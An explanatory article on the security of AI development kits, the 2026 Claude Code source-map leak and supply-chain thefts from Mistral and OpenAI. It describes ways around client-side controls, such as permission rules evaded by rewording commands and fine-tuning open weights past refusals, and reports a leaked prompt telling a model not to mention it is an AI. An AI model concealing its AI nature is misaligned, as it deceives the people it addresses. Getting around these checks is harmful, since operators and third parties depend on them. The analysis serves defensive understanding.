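# Leaked commercial AI development kits and the security of distributed AI control components

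## What is in a commercial AI development kit, and which parts control the system?

An AI development kit is the software that a company uses, or supplies to its customers, to build on its AI models. It consists of libraries, agent software, code for tuning and serving models, and configuration. Companies such as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, install some of this software on their customers' computers and keep the rest on their own servers. Some parts of the kit are control components, which direct or limit what a model does. Examples include standing instructions, rules that forbid certain commands, and filters that screen answers.

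These components run on different machines controlled by different people, so securing an AI system requires protecting more than the model. Someone who obtains one component may learn how a product works, run it without its maker's involvement, remove a limit from it or, in worse cases, alter the copy that other people use. What they can do depends on the component and where it runs.

### The parts, from the laptop to the server

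A client library, which vendors usually call an SDK (software development kit), is code that lets a program send requests to a model and read the replies. It runs on the user's machine or on the product developer's servers. Many client libraries contain little beyond addresses and message formats, but some also include controls. According to Anthropic's documentation, the Claude Agent SDK lets developers set permission modes and rules, and supply their own function to decide permission requests that the rules leave open.

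The agent harness is the program around a model that gives it tools, memory and permissions and carries out its actions. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven coding agents and describes an agent as a model plus a harness. The smallest harness in the study has roughly 100 lines of Python, one tool, and no safety controls except limits on cost and steps. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has 43 tools.

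*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages that each turn of such an agent follows. The harness gathers instructions, project files, the conversation so far and a list of tools. The model reads these and proposes an action, such as running a command. The harness then authorises the action and carries it out, and the result goes into the context for the next turn. The model therefore does not act on the computer directly. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, Claude Code's harness runs locally and sends prompts to the model over the network, although sessions started on the web run on machines that Anthropic manages.

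The system prompt contains the operator's standing instructions and is placed before the user's messages. It is often assembled from several parts. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a harness that builds every call from a base prompt plus instructions and reminders from whichever planning and memory components are switched on. If a harness assembles the prompt on the user's machine, the user can inspect the text there. Other products add the prompt on the server.

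Permission rules list what the agent may do without asking, what needs a person's approval and what it may not do at all. They are normally stored in settings files on the user's machine. Claude Code checks the "deny" rules first, then "ask", then "allow", and the first match decides. Anthropic stresses that Claude Code enforces these rules, not the model, so wording in a prompt affects what the model attempts but not what Claude Code permits. The rules match the text of a command, so a rule against `git push` misses `git -C . push`, which does the same thing. A sandbox closes such gaps. According to the University of Vermont's guide for Claude Code users, permission rules run inside the Claude Code process, whereas the operating system's kernel enforces the sandbox on shell commands, whatever they do.

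A harness may also contain a control that nobody has turned on. Zhu and colleagues checked 40 coding harnesses for ten security mechanisms, such as network isolation, read-only mode and command blocklists. Of the 400 combinations of harness and mechanism, they confirmed that the mechanism was present in 205, and it was opt-in in 109 of those. The opt-in count slightly overstates the problem because it includes auto-approve, which removes confirmations and ought to be off by default. Without auto-approve, 83 of 175 confirmed mechanisms do nothing until a user enables them. For closed-source products, the researchers could not determine whether the mechanism was present in 69 of 130 combinations, so customers often cannot tell from public material which mechanisms they have.

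Feature flags let a vendor use its own server to turn functions on or off in programs that people have already installed. Remote configuration extends this to settings of any kind. The evidence that Claude Code fetches flags from Anthropic is thin. It comes from *How Claude Code tracks your coding sessions*, one developer's account of taking the program apart. Anthropic's official documentation for remote configuration, *Server-managed settings*, describes how the owner of a business account writes settings in a web console, and how every eligible client in that organisation fetches them at start-up and then hourly. The settings can include hooks, which are shell commands that run on the developer's own machine at set moments. An interactive session shows a dialog before it accepts a hook, but a non-interactive run cannot show one and applies the settings for that run anyway.

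The safety classifier is a separate model that screens inputs or outputs for forbidden content, usually on the vendor's servers. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that when a classifier intervenes, the developer receives a normal response marked as a refusal, often with a category such as cyber harm or biological harm. The refusal can arrive before any output or partway through an answer. Developers can also run a classifier on their own hardware, using the open models that OpenAI has released and describes in its *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report*.

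The model weights, the numbers learned in training, sit behind the classifier. Serving code loads the weights onto processors and uses them to answer requests. Fine-tuning code trains a finished model further on new data, which can change its behaviour. This training can produce an adapter, a small set of additional weights that works only with the model it modifies. For most commercial products, all of this stays on the vendor's servers. Open-weight models are the exception, because their makers have published the weights for download.

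Access tokens and signing keys are secrets rather than software. A token is a string of characters that a server accepts as proof that the holder may do something. It is stored on the user's machine or in an automated build system. A vendor uses a signing key to mark a file as its own, so that users can check where the file came from. The key should stay in the vendor's build system or in special hardware.

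Suppose that someone holds a copy of one of these parts and nothing else:

| Part | Usual place | What reading it gives | Run it without the vendor? | Change one's own copy? | Change other people's copies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client library | User's machine | Message formats, server addresses | Yes, but it needs a model to call | Yes | No |
| Agent harness | User's machine | The tools, the checks and their gaps | Yes, with another model behind it | Yes | No |
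| System prompt | Harness or server | The operator's instructions | Yes, as text for another model | Only where the client supplies it | No |
| Permission rules | User's machine | What the agent may do unasked | Yes, inside the harness | Yes, unless an administrator has locked them | Only with write access to a shared project |
| Feature flags and remote configuration | Vendor's server, with a copy on the client | Which functions and limits are on | Yes, from the local copy | Yes, the local copy | Only with an administrator's account or control of the server |
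| Safety classifier | Vendor's server | Little directly, but unlimited private trials | Yes, with suitable hardware | Yes, while the vendor's copy stays as it was | No |
| Adapter | Vendor's server | Little directly | Only with the model it modifies | Yes | No |
| Fine-tuning and serving code | Vendor's server | Methods of training and running models | Only with some model's weights | Yes | No |
| Model weights | Vendor's server, or anywhere if open-weight | Little directly, but unlimited private trials | Yes, with serving code and hardware | Yes, by fine-tuning | No |
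| Access token | User's machine or build system | Nothing of interest in itself | No, it works only on the service that accepts it | Not applicable | Yes, if it permits publishing |
| Signing key | Vendor's build system | Nothing of interest in itself | Yes, it signs files offline | Not applicable | Only with a way to deliver the signed file |

The last column is nearly empty because copying a file doesn't change anyone else's copy. An attacker needs a delivery channel to reach other people's machines.

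### A coding assistant split between laptop and server

In a hypothetical coding assistant, the client on a developer's laptop contains the harness, the system prompt and two permission rules: ask before running any shell command, and never open the folder with the passwords. The vendor's server has the weights and a safety classifier, and it checks an access token on every request.

The developer asks the assistant to fix a failing test. The client sends the system prompt, her request and some code to the server, which checks the token, screens the input and runs the model. The model returns a proposal to run the test suite, and the classifier lets it through. On the laptop, the "ask" rule applies, so the client prompts her for approval. She agrees, and the client runs the tests and sends the result to the server for the next turn.

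She then edits the client. She deletes both permission rules, along with the code that enforces them, so the assistant runs any command and opens any folder without prompting her for approval. She also replaces the system prompt with her own. The server can't reliably detect these changes because it receives only the client's requests. But when she asks for working malware, her request passes through the same classifier as before, and the server returns a refusal. Deleting the client code that displays refusals wouldn't get her the malware, because the server never sent any. The vendor can also cancel her token.

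In this example, the local checks protect the developer and her employer from the agent's mistakes, so by editing her own client she has mostly removed her own protection. The checks that protect the vendor and third parties from her run on the server.

Engineers knew long before language models that a server should not depend on the client for its own protection. MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses lists this flaw as *CWE-602*. An attacker can modify the client and so bypass any protection the maker put there, according to the wording reproduced in GCVE's *Client-Side Enforcement of Server-Side Security*. Anthropic calls its remote settings "a client-side control, not a security boundary". On a computer that the employer does not manage, a user can get around them without administrator rights.

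It can be harder to tell whether a given check falls on the client or the server side. Before Claude Code fetches a web page, it sends the site's name to Anthropic's server, which compares it with a blocklist, but one setting on the client turns the whole check off. The check falls on the client side because the laptop is the machine that can stop the fetch. Vendors also have some choice about which functions to keep on the server. *Production-Grade AI Coding System for Client-Side Development* (2026) describes a design that puts planning on a server and leaves code editing to the agent on the client, so a copy of that client would reveal less about how the product plans its work.

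Suppose instead that the developer obtains the weights and the serving code. She runs the model on her own hardware and points the client at it, so her requests no longer pass through the vendor's classifier and she needs no token. The model still refuses what it was trained to refuse, at least until someone fine-tunes it. When OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, it warned in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* that attackers could fine-tune them to get past refusals, and that it would then be unable to add protections or revoke access. It also said some developers would have to rebuild the safeguards that its own service normally supplies.

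The main remaining dependence is on hardware. The smaller of those two models needs 16 GB of memory and the larger runs on a single 80 GB processor, according to the announcement text in *OpenAI releases gpt-oss*. Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model as of July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, its weights take up 1.4 terabytes, so holding them in memory requires eighteen 80 GB processors. That is within reach of a company or a well-funded criminal group, but not of a developer with a laptop.

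### Publication, theft and tampering

Confidentiality means that sensitive information does not reach unauthorised parties, according to one of the definitions collected by NIST, the US standards institute. The Open Source Security Foundation's *CIA Triad* defines integrity as guarding information against improper modification or destruction.

The word "leak" tends to cover both accidental publication and theft. A company might accidentally publish confidential material, for example by leaving a source map (a debugging file that links compressed program code back to the original source) in a public download. In a theft, an intruder or an employee with legitimate access takes the material without permission. Neither changes how customers' copies work or what the vendor's servers enforce.

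Tampering is a loss of integrity in which someone alters a component that other people rely on. It doesn't have to expose a secret. An open-source harness has no hidden source code to leak, but an altered copy can still delete files or send passwords to a stranger.

Tampering and leaks also require different repairs. A vendor can withdraw an altered version and issue a clean one, which restores integrity for everyone who updates but does not undo what the altered code already did. No one can recall leaked copies, and the harm they cause depends on which part leaked. A company can cancel a token in minutes and rewrite a system prompt in a day, but it can replace exposed weights only with a different model, and anyone who has a copy can keep running the old one.

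Makers usually distribute client software through a package registry, a public store from which developers install software. The best known are npm, for JavaScript, and PyPI, for Python. An August 2025 copy of Anthropic's *Data usage* says that users install Claude Code from npm. A maintainer uploads each new version with a publishing token. Developers then run a command that downloads the package and the other packages it depends on, generally without reading any of it. Everyone who installs that version receives everything in the upload, including any files the maker forgot to remove and any code an intruder added.

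The harm from a stolen token depends on what the token gives access to. An API key lets a thief use the model at the owner's expense. In Claude Code, the credential also determines which organisation's remote settings a session receives. A publishing token lets a thief upload a new version of the software under the maker's name. Signing releases helps only if the thief could not also get the signing key and users check the signatures. The theft is a loss of confidentiality, and it becomes a loss of integrity on each machine that installs the thief's version.

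## How did a packaging error publish the source code of Claude Code?

At the end of March 2026, Anthropic mistakenly included a source map in version 2.1.88 of Claude Code when it uploaded the package to npm, the channel it uses to deliver the product to customers. Engineers use source maps for debugging, and this one let anyone who downloaded the package read the original source code of the agent harness.

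### From compressed code back to the original

Programmers write code with descriptive names and with comments that explain it. Before release, a tool called a bundler joins the files and compresses them, which strips out the comments and cuts many names down to a letter or two. The computer runs the compressed version just as well, but people struggle to read it. Suppose that a file called `retry.ts` has two lines:

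```
// The server blocks a client after four tries
const maxRetries = 3;
```

The bundler turns them into this:

```
const a=3;
```

If the compressed program crashes, the error report gives a position in the compressed code. In an example from basnet-dev (2026), that position is character 45,892 of line 1, which is little help to an engineer. So the bundler can also write a source map:

```
{
  "version": 3,
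  "sources": ["src/retry.ts"],
  "sourcesContent": ["// The server blocks a client after four tries\nconst maxRetries = 3;"],
  "names": ["maxRetries"],
  "mappings": "AACA,MAAMA,EAAa"
}
```

The `mappings` field links positions in the compressed code to positions in the original source. Its letters stand for numbers. In the group `MAAMA`, M is six and A is zero, so a debugger moves six characters along the compressed line, stays in the same source file and on the same source line, moves six characters along that source line, and uses name number zero. From this it can work out that `a` in the compressed code is `maxRetries` in the original.

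The `sourcesContent` field contains the full text of `retry.ts`, so a short script can copy it out and save it under the name in `sources` without any of that decoding. The recovered file has both original lines, including the comment about the server, which the compressed code omits.

The `sourcesContent` field is optional. A map without it reveals file names, variable names and positions, but not the code. *VibeGuard* (Xie, 2026), a paper about a tool that checks packages before release, treats a map without the field as a minor leak and a map with the field filled in as complete disclosure of the source. A map can also list web addresses from which a debugger fetches the original files. Journalists disagreed about which kind of map Anthropic had shipped.

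### The release of version 2.1.88

Anthropic's changelog dates the release to 30 March, according to Penligent's *Claude Code Source Map Leak, What Was Exposed and What It Means*. VentureBeat (2026) reports that it went live early on 31 March. Both dates may be right, since late evening on 30 March in California is early on 31 March in New York. By 4:23 am New York time on 31 March, Chaofan Shou, an intern at the blockchain start-up Solayer Labs, had announced the discovery on X with a link to an archive of the code. The post later drew more than 28.8 million views, according to The Hacker News (2026).

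Developers copied the code to GitHub within hours. One of them, ukgorclawbot-stack, opened a repository at 14:24 UTC, six hours after Shou's post. *Claude Code 2.1.88 Source Restored* (ukgorclawbot-stack, 2026) describes the full method, which involves downloading the package with npm's own command, unpacking it, and running a script of about fifteen lines that applies the steps in the `retry.ts` example to every file in the map.

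The published figures for the leaked source map mostly agree, despite apparent differences. Most reports give its size as 59.8 MB and a few as 57 MB, which is the same size in two units (a megabyte can mean a million bytes or 1,048,576). The file counts range from about 1,900 to more than 4,600. The map has 4,756 entries, by ukgorclawbot-stack's count. In *claude-code-2.1.88*, another repository of the extracted code, Exhen counts 1,902 application files, four small stubs and 2,850 third-party files that Claude Code depends on, which also total 4,756. About 60% of the files were therefore third-party code, and the often-quoted figure of 512,000 lines covers only the roughly 1,900 files that were Anthropic's.

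Anthropic removed the version from npm and replaced it with one that had no source maps, according to heise online's *Claude Code unintentionally open source*, but by then this did little to limit the spread. The Hacker News found a GitHub copy that had been forked, or duplicated by other users, 82,000 times, while *Inside Claude Code* put the number of forks at more than 40,000. These counts may overstate how many people have the code, because the mirror that heise online had linked to soon contained what looked like a Python rewrite, and people who forked it after that may have received only the rewrite. GitHub disabled more than 8,100 repositories after Anthropic sent takedown notices, according to PiunikaWeb (2026), but The Hacker News could still find the code in a public repository.

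### Did the map contain the code, or point to it?

In one version of events, the source map pointed to the source code but did not contain it. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* describes a file that pointed to a zip archive on Anthropic's own cloud storage. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* gives the same account and identifies the storage as a bucket on Cloudflare's R2 service. This version seems to have come from the leak's discoverer, since SC Media's *Claude Code source code inadvertently leaked* attributes it to Shou.

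In the other version, the source map itself contained the source code. Xie and *Weaponizing Trust Signals*, an analysis by the security company Trend Micro, both give this account, although Trend Micro also mentions a public R2 bucket.

If the map only pointed to an archive, Anthropic would have made two mistakes, one in the package and one in its cloud storage, but it could have stopped further downloads from the bucket by closing it. If the map contained the code, everyone who had installed version 2.1.88 already had the source on their own disk.

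The published map contained the code itself. According to ukgorclawbot-stack, all 4,756 entries in the map include their full text, and the extraction script reads only the map. The same user compared the result with another person's extraction and found that all 1,902 shared files matched exactly. Exhen's script also works from the map alone. These accounts are anonymous, and their agreement doesn't prove that the file is genuine, because they could all have started from one doctored copy. But Anthropic has confirmed that the release included internal source code, and nobody seems to have reported a copy of the map without the text. An archive may also have existed on R2, and Shou may have found it first, but people could extract the code without it.

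### Why the map was in the package

The cause is harder to establish, because the evidence is inside Anthropic. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, gave an explanation on X, which ITPro's *‘There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated’* reports along with the company's statement. There are three explanations in circulation:

| Cause given | Who gives it | What it rests on |
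|---|---|---|
| No rule kept map files out of the package | Trend Micro, Xie; heise online calls a faulty package configuration likely | Inference from the published package |
| A bug in Bun, the tool that builds Claude Code | Xie, as an aggravating factor | A bug report about Bun from March 2026 |
| Human error in a manual release step | ITPro, quoting Anthropic and Cherny | Anthropic's knowledge of its own process |

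The first explanation is almost true by definition. Publishing to npm packs up the project folder, minus whatever a file called `.npmignore` excludes, unless the developer lists the files to include in a field of `package.json`. The source map reached the registry, so whichever method Anthropic used did not keep it out. That doesn't show whether the rule was missing or wrong, or whether someone had assembled the folder by hand. Xie is more specific, saying that source maps were switched on in `tsconfig.json` with no matching exclusion. But Exhen points out that the map did not include `tsconfig.json` or the bundler's configuration, so outsiders could not have read those settings there. Xie's description is therefore best taken as a plausible reconstruction.

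The Bun explanation is weak. Xie cites bug report 28001, but the repair proposed on 11 March in *fix(html): disable source maps in production mode for HTML bundles* (robobun, 2026) shows that the bug was in Bun's web server, which sent source maps to visitors' browsers even when the developer had set it to production mode. Claude Code is a command-line program that Anthropic packages and uploads to a registry, a process that involves no web server. Cherny also denied that Bun was involved in the leak.

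Trend Micro and InfoQ make the weaker claim that Bun generates source maps by default. If that is right, it would explain why the map existed, but a map on a build machine does no harm unless someone publishes it.

Anthropic called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". Cherny blamed a manual deployment step that he said the team should have automated better, and added that such mistakes are the fault of the process, never of one person. This admission is reasonably good evidence, though it also suited the company, because the obvious alternative was a break-in. There is no sign of one. Attackers had published poisoned versions of axios, an npm package that Claude Code depends on, a few hours before Shou's post, but InfoQ and VentureBeat both treat that attack as separate.

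Fortune's report on the leak, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026), includes conflicting accounts of the cause. Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, suggested that someone had taken a shortcut around the normal release safeguards. Anthropic replied that nobody had bypassed them. If Anthropic is right, the safeguards were in place and still failed to stop the release of a 59.8 MB debugging file.

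Xie attributes the leak to "vibe coding", in which people let an AI write software and barely review the result. Xie's main evidence is a remark by Claude Code's development lead that the tool had written all of his contributions to it. The worry may be fair for AI-written configuration in general, but it is hard to reconcile with Cherny's explanation that the fault was in a step a person still did by hand.

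Cherny said his team had made a few improvements to the automation and had a couple more on the way. Anthropic had not published details of the changes when InfoQ wrote about the leak.

### What got out

The leak exposed the harness's tool code. InfoQ describes roughly 40 tools, each with its own permission check, as well as the code that sends requests to the model, runs several agents in parallel and connects to code editors. InfoQ's figure of about 46,000 lines for the component that handles model requests is probably a mistake. CodePawl (2026), in *Claude Code source code leaked again via npm source map*, lists a file of that name as "46K" and another as "785K". These must be file sizes in kilobytes, since 785,000 lines would exceed the whole codebase.

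The leak also exposed the permission logic. VentureBeat mentions more than 2,500 lines that check shell commands, as well as the code that decides when hooks and outside tool servers may run. The prompts leaked too, including one for Undercover Mode, a feature Anthropic's staff use when they contribute to public software projects. The prompt instructs the model to keep internal codenames and other company information out of anything it publishes. According to InfoQ, it also stops the model from mentioning that it is an AI. That goes beyond protecting trade secrets, which helps explain why the prompt attracted so much attention.

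Some of the exposed code protects Anthropic's business. One mechanism adds fake tool definitions to Claude Code's requests, so that a competitor who records the traffic to train a rival model collects false data. NodeSource's *Anthropic Accidentally Leaked Claude Code's Entire Source* reports that another attaches a cryptographic code to each request to prove it comes from the genuine program. Mechanisms like the fake definitions work partly because competitors don't know about them, so publication weakens them more than it weakens an ordinary permission check.

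The leaked code also included features that Anthropic had built but not released. Axios reports dozens of feature flags for them. KAIROS would keep Claude Code running in the background, where it could act without a request, though Trend Micro notes that it is allowed to hold up the user for at most 15 seconds per cycle. A related process, autoDream, tidies the agent's stored memories while the user is away. ULTRAPLAN appears to send long planning tasks to cloud servers, and BUDDY is a virtual pet. Comments in the code also contained internal test results. VentureBeat quotes a "false claims rate" of 29 to 30% for the eighth version of a model codenamed Capybara, up from 16.7% for the fourth. It's not clear what the test measured, but companies don't usually publish such figures for unfinished models.

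The leak revealed more than customers could already read in their own copies of Claude Code. One commenter quoted by InfoQ argued that anyone who really wanted the code already had it, because every customer's copy included the compressed program, with the prompts as readable text. The commenter is partly right, since a vendor cannot hide a program that it installs on customers' machines. But the compressed version has no comments and few meaningful names, and it may also lack whole passages. According to bits-bytes-nn's *Claude Code Exposed* (2026), Anthropic's build process separates internal from external versions by removing code that the external version doesn't use. A source map stores each file as it was before the removal, so it can restore code that customers never had. By comparison, Anthropic's official public repository for Claude Code had about 279 files, mostly scripts and configuration,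 according to the same analysis.

### What did not get out

Nolan reports that the package did not contain the weights of the Claude models, and a 59.8 MB file would be far too small to hold them. InfoQ notes that the leak concerned the command-line tool, not the claude.ai website. Anyone who wanted to use Claude still needed an Anthropic account.

Anthropic also said that the leak involved no sensitive customer data or credentials. *VibeGuard* appears to contradict this. In a passage about passwords and other secrets that programmers leave in code, Xie writes that the Claude Code source maps contained the addresses of internal databases. If Xie is right, Anthropic's statement seems incomplete.

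The claim has weak support, however. Xie gives no source for it and quotes none of the addresses. Xie's own replica of the Claude Code leak, one of eight small projects built to test the tool, also leaves out the detail. Xie labelled each project with the kinds of flaw it contained, and the replica's labels are source exposure and faulty configuration. Two of the other projects are labelled as having hard-coded secrets, but the replica is not.

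Even if the addresses were there, the two statements could both be true, because a database's address gives its location but not the credentials needed to log in. If the company keeps the database on a network that outsiders can't reach, an attacker with only the address learns of a target and something about the company's systems. The statements would conflict if the addresses included usernames and passwords, as database connection addresses commonly do, but Xie does not say that these did.

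Paz told Fortune, more modestly, that the code could reveal non-public details such as internal APIs (the interfaces through which programs communicate) and processes. That seems likely for half a million lines of a company's internal code, and Anthropic did not deny it in its statement. Outsiders can also check the claim about credentials, which is unusual for a company's statement after a leak. Thousands of developers have searched these files, many hoping to find something embarrassing. A working password would have been the most newsworthy item in the leak, and none of the reports on its contents mentions one. Anthropic's statement is therefore probably accurate, but the code could still help an attacker even if it contains no credentials.

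### The exposures before it

Nolan reports that an early version of Claude Code had already exposed its source code in a similar way in February 2025, and that Anthropic withdrew the software and had the public copies taken down. CodePawl says that the cause was again source maps in the npm package, and that after Anthropic deleted the maps, one person recovered the code from a text editor's undo history.

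The best evidence for this episode is a March 2025 complaint to GitHub in which Anthropic (2025) asked for the removal of a project called OpenAGI. According to the project's description, its author had extracted the TypeScript code from the official Claude Code package and removed the login requirement. GitHub acted against a network of 15 repositories. However, Anthropic named its own GitHub repository as the original work and said that this repository had at first contained more files than it did later, so the code may have leaked through the package, the repository or both.

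Reports also disagree on how often this has happened. Axios and NDTV's *Anthropic's AI Coding Tool Leaks Its Own Source Code* count the 2026 leak as the second. CodePawl counts it as the third and dates another to about September 2025. Two is the safer count, because CodePawl gives no source and InfoQ says only that the 2026 leak was "reportedly" the third.

The third exposure released no software. On 26 March 2026, five days before Shou's post, Fortune reported that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 files open to the public. According to The Hacker News, they were accessible through the content management system the company uses to edit its website. Among them was a draft blog post about an unreleased model called Claude Mythos, also known inside the company as Capybara. The draft described a new tier of model, larger, more capable and more expensive than Opus, then Anthropic's top tier,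 and warned of unprecedented cybersecurity risks. Anthropic then acknowledged that it was testing the model with early customers. The draft also helps interpret the leaked code, from which VentureBeat and InfoQ took Capybara to be a variant of Claude 4.6. The draft is the better guide because it is Anthropic's own description.

In all three cases Anthropic itself put the material in a public place, so its defences against intruders were irrelevant. Outsiders had copies before the company withdrew anything. The first and second leaks of Claude Code, thirteen months apart, suggest that whatever Anthropic repaired in 2025 either did not last or did not cover the manual step that Cherny described.

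The three leaks did not all have the same technical fault, so no single technical fix would have prevented them all. A rule against map files would have prevented the March 2026 leak and perhaps the February 2025 one, but it would not have kept the Mythos draft private. To catch all three before an outsider did, someone at Anthropic would have had to check what outsiders could see, by unpacking the finished package and opening the website without logging in.

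## How have intruders and insiders taken code and models from AI companies?

Since 2022, several AI companies have lost material to intruders with stolen tokens or to employees who copied files they were authorized to open. Anthropic could have caught its leaks by checking what it had published, but that check does little in these cases. In most of them, the public knows what was taken only from the companies' statements or from the people trying to sell it.

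### The poisoned Mistral AI libraries

Mistral AI is a French company that develops open-weight models and proprietary software, according to ForkLog. Its security trouble in May 2026 started when a hacking group called TeamPCP put malware into the npm packages of TanStack, a collection of free software for building user interfaces. The attack was part of a campaign known as Mini Shai-Hulud. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reports that TanStack has more than 177 million downloads a week.

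The malware was a worm, a program that spreads by itself. It collected passwords, tokens and keys from each machine it infected, and used any that allowed publishing to release infected versions of more packages. OSV's *MAL-2026-3608* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, lists both behaviours for Mistral's Python library and adds that the malware tried to remain on the machine. Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* reports that the attackers also hijacked tokens that automated build systems use, so infected versions went out through projects' normal release process, some with valid provenance records. The security company SOCRadar counts over 170 affected packages, while Hackread counts over 400.

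Mistral AI attributes its infected releases to the worm in *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026), its advisory MAI-2026-002. The company says that a developer's device was involved and that its global infrastructure was not affected. The advisory leaves out the steps in between, but based on the worm's known behaviour, the developer's machine probably installed an infected TanStack package, which let the worm find and use credentials for publishing Mistral's libraries.

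Nine of the ten infected releases were on npm: three versions each of Mistral's main client library and its editions for Microsoft's and Google's clouds. GitLab's *GHSA-jgg6-4rpr-wfh7* (2026) lists them as available for just over three hours, from 22:45 UTC on 11 May to 01:53 on 12 May. The tenth, version 2.4.6 of the Python library, went up on PyPI between 00:00 and 01:00 on 12 May and came down between 03:00 and 04:00, so it was online for two to four hours.

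The npm releases did no damage. The attackers' setup script mistakenly pointed to a file missing from the package, so the malicious code could not run. GitLab's entry describes a "broken dropper" (a dropper is a small program that installs malware) and rates the effect on confidentiality, integrity and availability as none. Mistral still told customers to remove the packages.

The PyPI release did work. The attackers had added code to a file that Python runs whenever a program loads the library, so the code ran when the package was first used rather than when it was installed. It ran only on Linux, the system that most servers use. It downloaded another program, saved it in a temporary folder as `transformers.pyz` and started it in the background. Transformers is also the name of a widely used AI library, so an engineer who saw the name in a list of running programs might not have suspected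 anything. This second program searched the machine for credentials. TechRadar's *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* reports that Microsoft's threat researchers also identified it as a credential stealer.

Mistral warned that even after the release was removed, copies could remain in package caches, container images (packaged copies of a program and everything it needs) and lockfiles, which list the exact versions to install. It advised affected customers to clean their systems and replace every secret those systems could reach. The advisory does not give the number of customers who installed version 2.4.6.

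The attackers had changed a client library and used it to steal from the people who relied on it. These releases did not alter any Mistral model or its safety limits.

### What TeamPCP offered for sale

Within days, an account using TeamPCP's name advertised Mistral's internal code on a hacking forum for $25,000. The seller claimed to have about 450 repositories (project folders with their history of changes), totaling around 5 GB. According to the listing, the repositories covered training, fine-tuning, benchmarking, inference (running finished models) and future projects. The seller promised the archive to a single buyer and threatened to publish everything if nobody bought it within a week. The price was negotiable, and the seller invited Mistral to make an offer.

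Hackread found no downloadable samples or technical proof in the post, only the names of 24 archives. Some names suggest fine-tuning and serving code, such as `mistral-finetune-internal` and `mistral-inference-internal`. Another, `pfizer-rfp-2025`, looks like work on a bid for a customer. Names alone are weak evidence, because a forger could invent several of them by adding "internal" to the names of Mistral's public repositories `mistral-finetune`, `mistral-inference` and `mistral-common`.

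Mistral confirmed to the news site BleepingComputer that the attackers had compromised a codebase management system and briefly contaminated some of its libraries, TechRadar reports. It told Hackread that the attackers had accessed only certain non-core repositories. It denied that they had compromised its hosted services, the user data it manages, or its research and testing environments.

Some private code was probably stolen, but the figure of 450 repositories is still only the seller's claim. TechRadar's article presents it as established. SOCRadar adds that TeamPCP got the code with credentials stolen from build systems, which is plausible but doesn't confirm the number of repositories. Mistral has not defined "non-core". The term could cover the fine-tuning and serving code in the listing, which a competitor might find useful even if Mistral's most valuable work was elsewhere.

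The statement to BleepingComputer also seems to conflict with the advisory, since most engineers would count the system that manages a company's code as infrastructure. Both could be true if the system belonged to an outside host and the worm took a login for it from the developer's device, but that's a guess.

The 5 GB archive is probably too small to contain a large model. At half a byte per parameter, it could hold about ten billion parameters, enough for one of the small models that Mistral already publishes. According to Hackread and TechRadar, the listing mentions code for training and delivering models but not the weights.

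### The September resale

On 16 September 2026, an account called "mrwho" offered for sale what it described as Mistral's full source code and said the company had suffered another breach since May. Mistral said it had found no evidence of this, but did not say whether the code on sale was genuine.

TechRadar compares the two listings using other outlets' work. FrenchBreaches examined a list of 339 files that the seller had shared and found at least four names that were also in TeamPCP's sample, including `mistral-inference-private` and `mistral-common-internal`. The CyberSec Guru found that the seller's account had joined the forum that month and had four posts. The account might belong to a scammer, a broker or an established criminal using a new name.

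The matching names fit a resale of the May material, but they don't rule out a second breach, because a new intruder could have copied the same repositories. According to TechRadar, better evidence for the seller's story would be files dated after 12 May or passwords that still worked after Mistral's clean-up. Nobody has produced either, and the samples that outsiders have analysed contained no customer data. A resale, or an attempt to sell data the seller doesn't have, is therefore more likely than a new breach.

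TeamPCP's promise to sell to only one buyer was unenforceable, because a buyer can resell the files and the thief can keep a copy. Mistral may face more listings like this one even if its security does not fail again.

Later in May, according to Hackread, TeamPCP was asking $95,000 for a larger haul of 3,800 internal repositories, taken from the code-hosting company GitHub through a malicious code-editor extension. The low price per repository in both sales may mean that stolen source code has few buyers. Established companies have good legal reasons to avoid it, and a criminal who wants working passwords can search the archive for those and ignore the rest.

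### The same worm at OpenAI

The TanStack infection also reached two employee devices at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the attackers accessed a limited number of internal source code repositories that the two employees could open. According to the company, the attackers took "only limited credential material" from the repositories and no other code or information. OpenAI found no evidence that they had reached user data or production systems, altered its software or used the stolen credentials.

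The affected repositories included the signing certificates for OpenAI's apps. The statement does not make clear whether the attackers copied the signing keys. It says that the keys for Windows, macOS, iOS and Android "were impacted" and describes their replacement as a precaution. OpenAI was right to assume that the keys had been copied, because it could not detect anyone using a copied key offline.

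Replacing the certificates took a month on the Mac. macOS normally requires apps from outside Apple's store to be signed and to pass a check called notarization. OpenAI arranged with platform providers to block new notarizations under the old certificate, so macOS would by default stop a fake app signed with a stolen key, although a user could still override the warning. Cancelling the certificate at once might have led macOS to block genuine apps when people downloaded or first opened them, so OpenAI gave users until 12 June to update. It also checked past notarizations and found no unexpected ones.

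OpenAI had already replaced macOS certificates after a similar incident weeks earlier, Hackread reports. In that incident, it downloaded a poisoned version of axios, the npm package that attackers compromised on the day of the Claude Code leak. It then began introducing stricter settings, including one that makes computers refuse package versions that are too new. The two infected devices did not yet have those settings, which OpenAI says would have prevented the download.

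Both Mistral and OpenAI describe the loss as limited, but OpenAI's account is more specific about what was taken. It lists the type of material, the number of devices and the certificates at risk. Mistral's advisory covers only the libraries, and the company addressed the repositories in statements to the press. OpenAI also brought in an outside forensics firm, but it published the conclusions itself, so they are not independent. Outsiders can still check some of the consequences, such as the new certificates.

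### From a forum to OpenAI's private code

In July 2026, researchers at the security company Hacktron entered OpenAI through its public discussion forum, intending to report what they found. The test was only partly authorised, because OpenAI's reward programme did not cover the forum, according to The Hacker News. OpenAI later paid the researchers $6,500, but said the payment was for the flaw on its own side, not for their actions against Discourse, the software that runs the forum.

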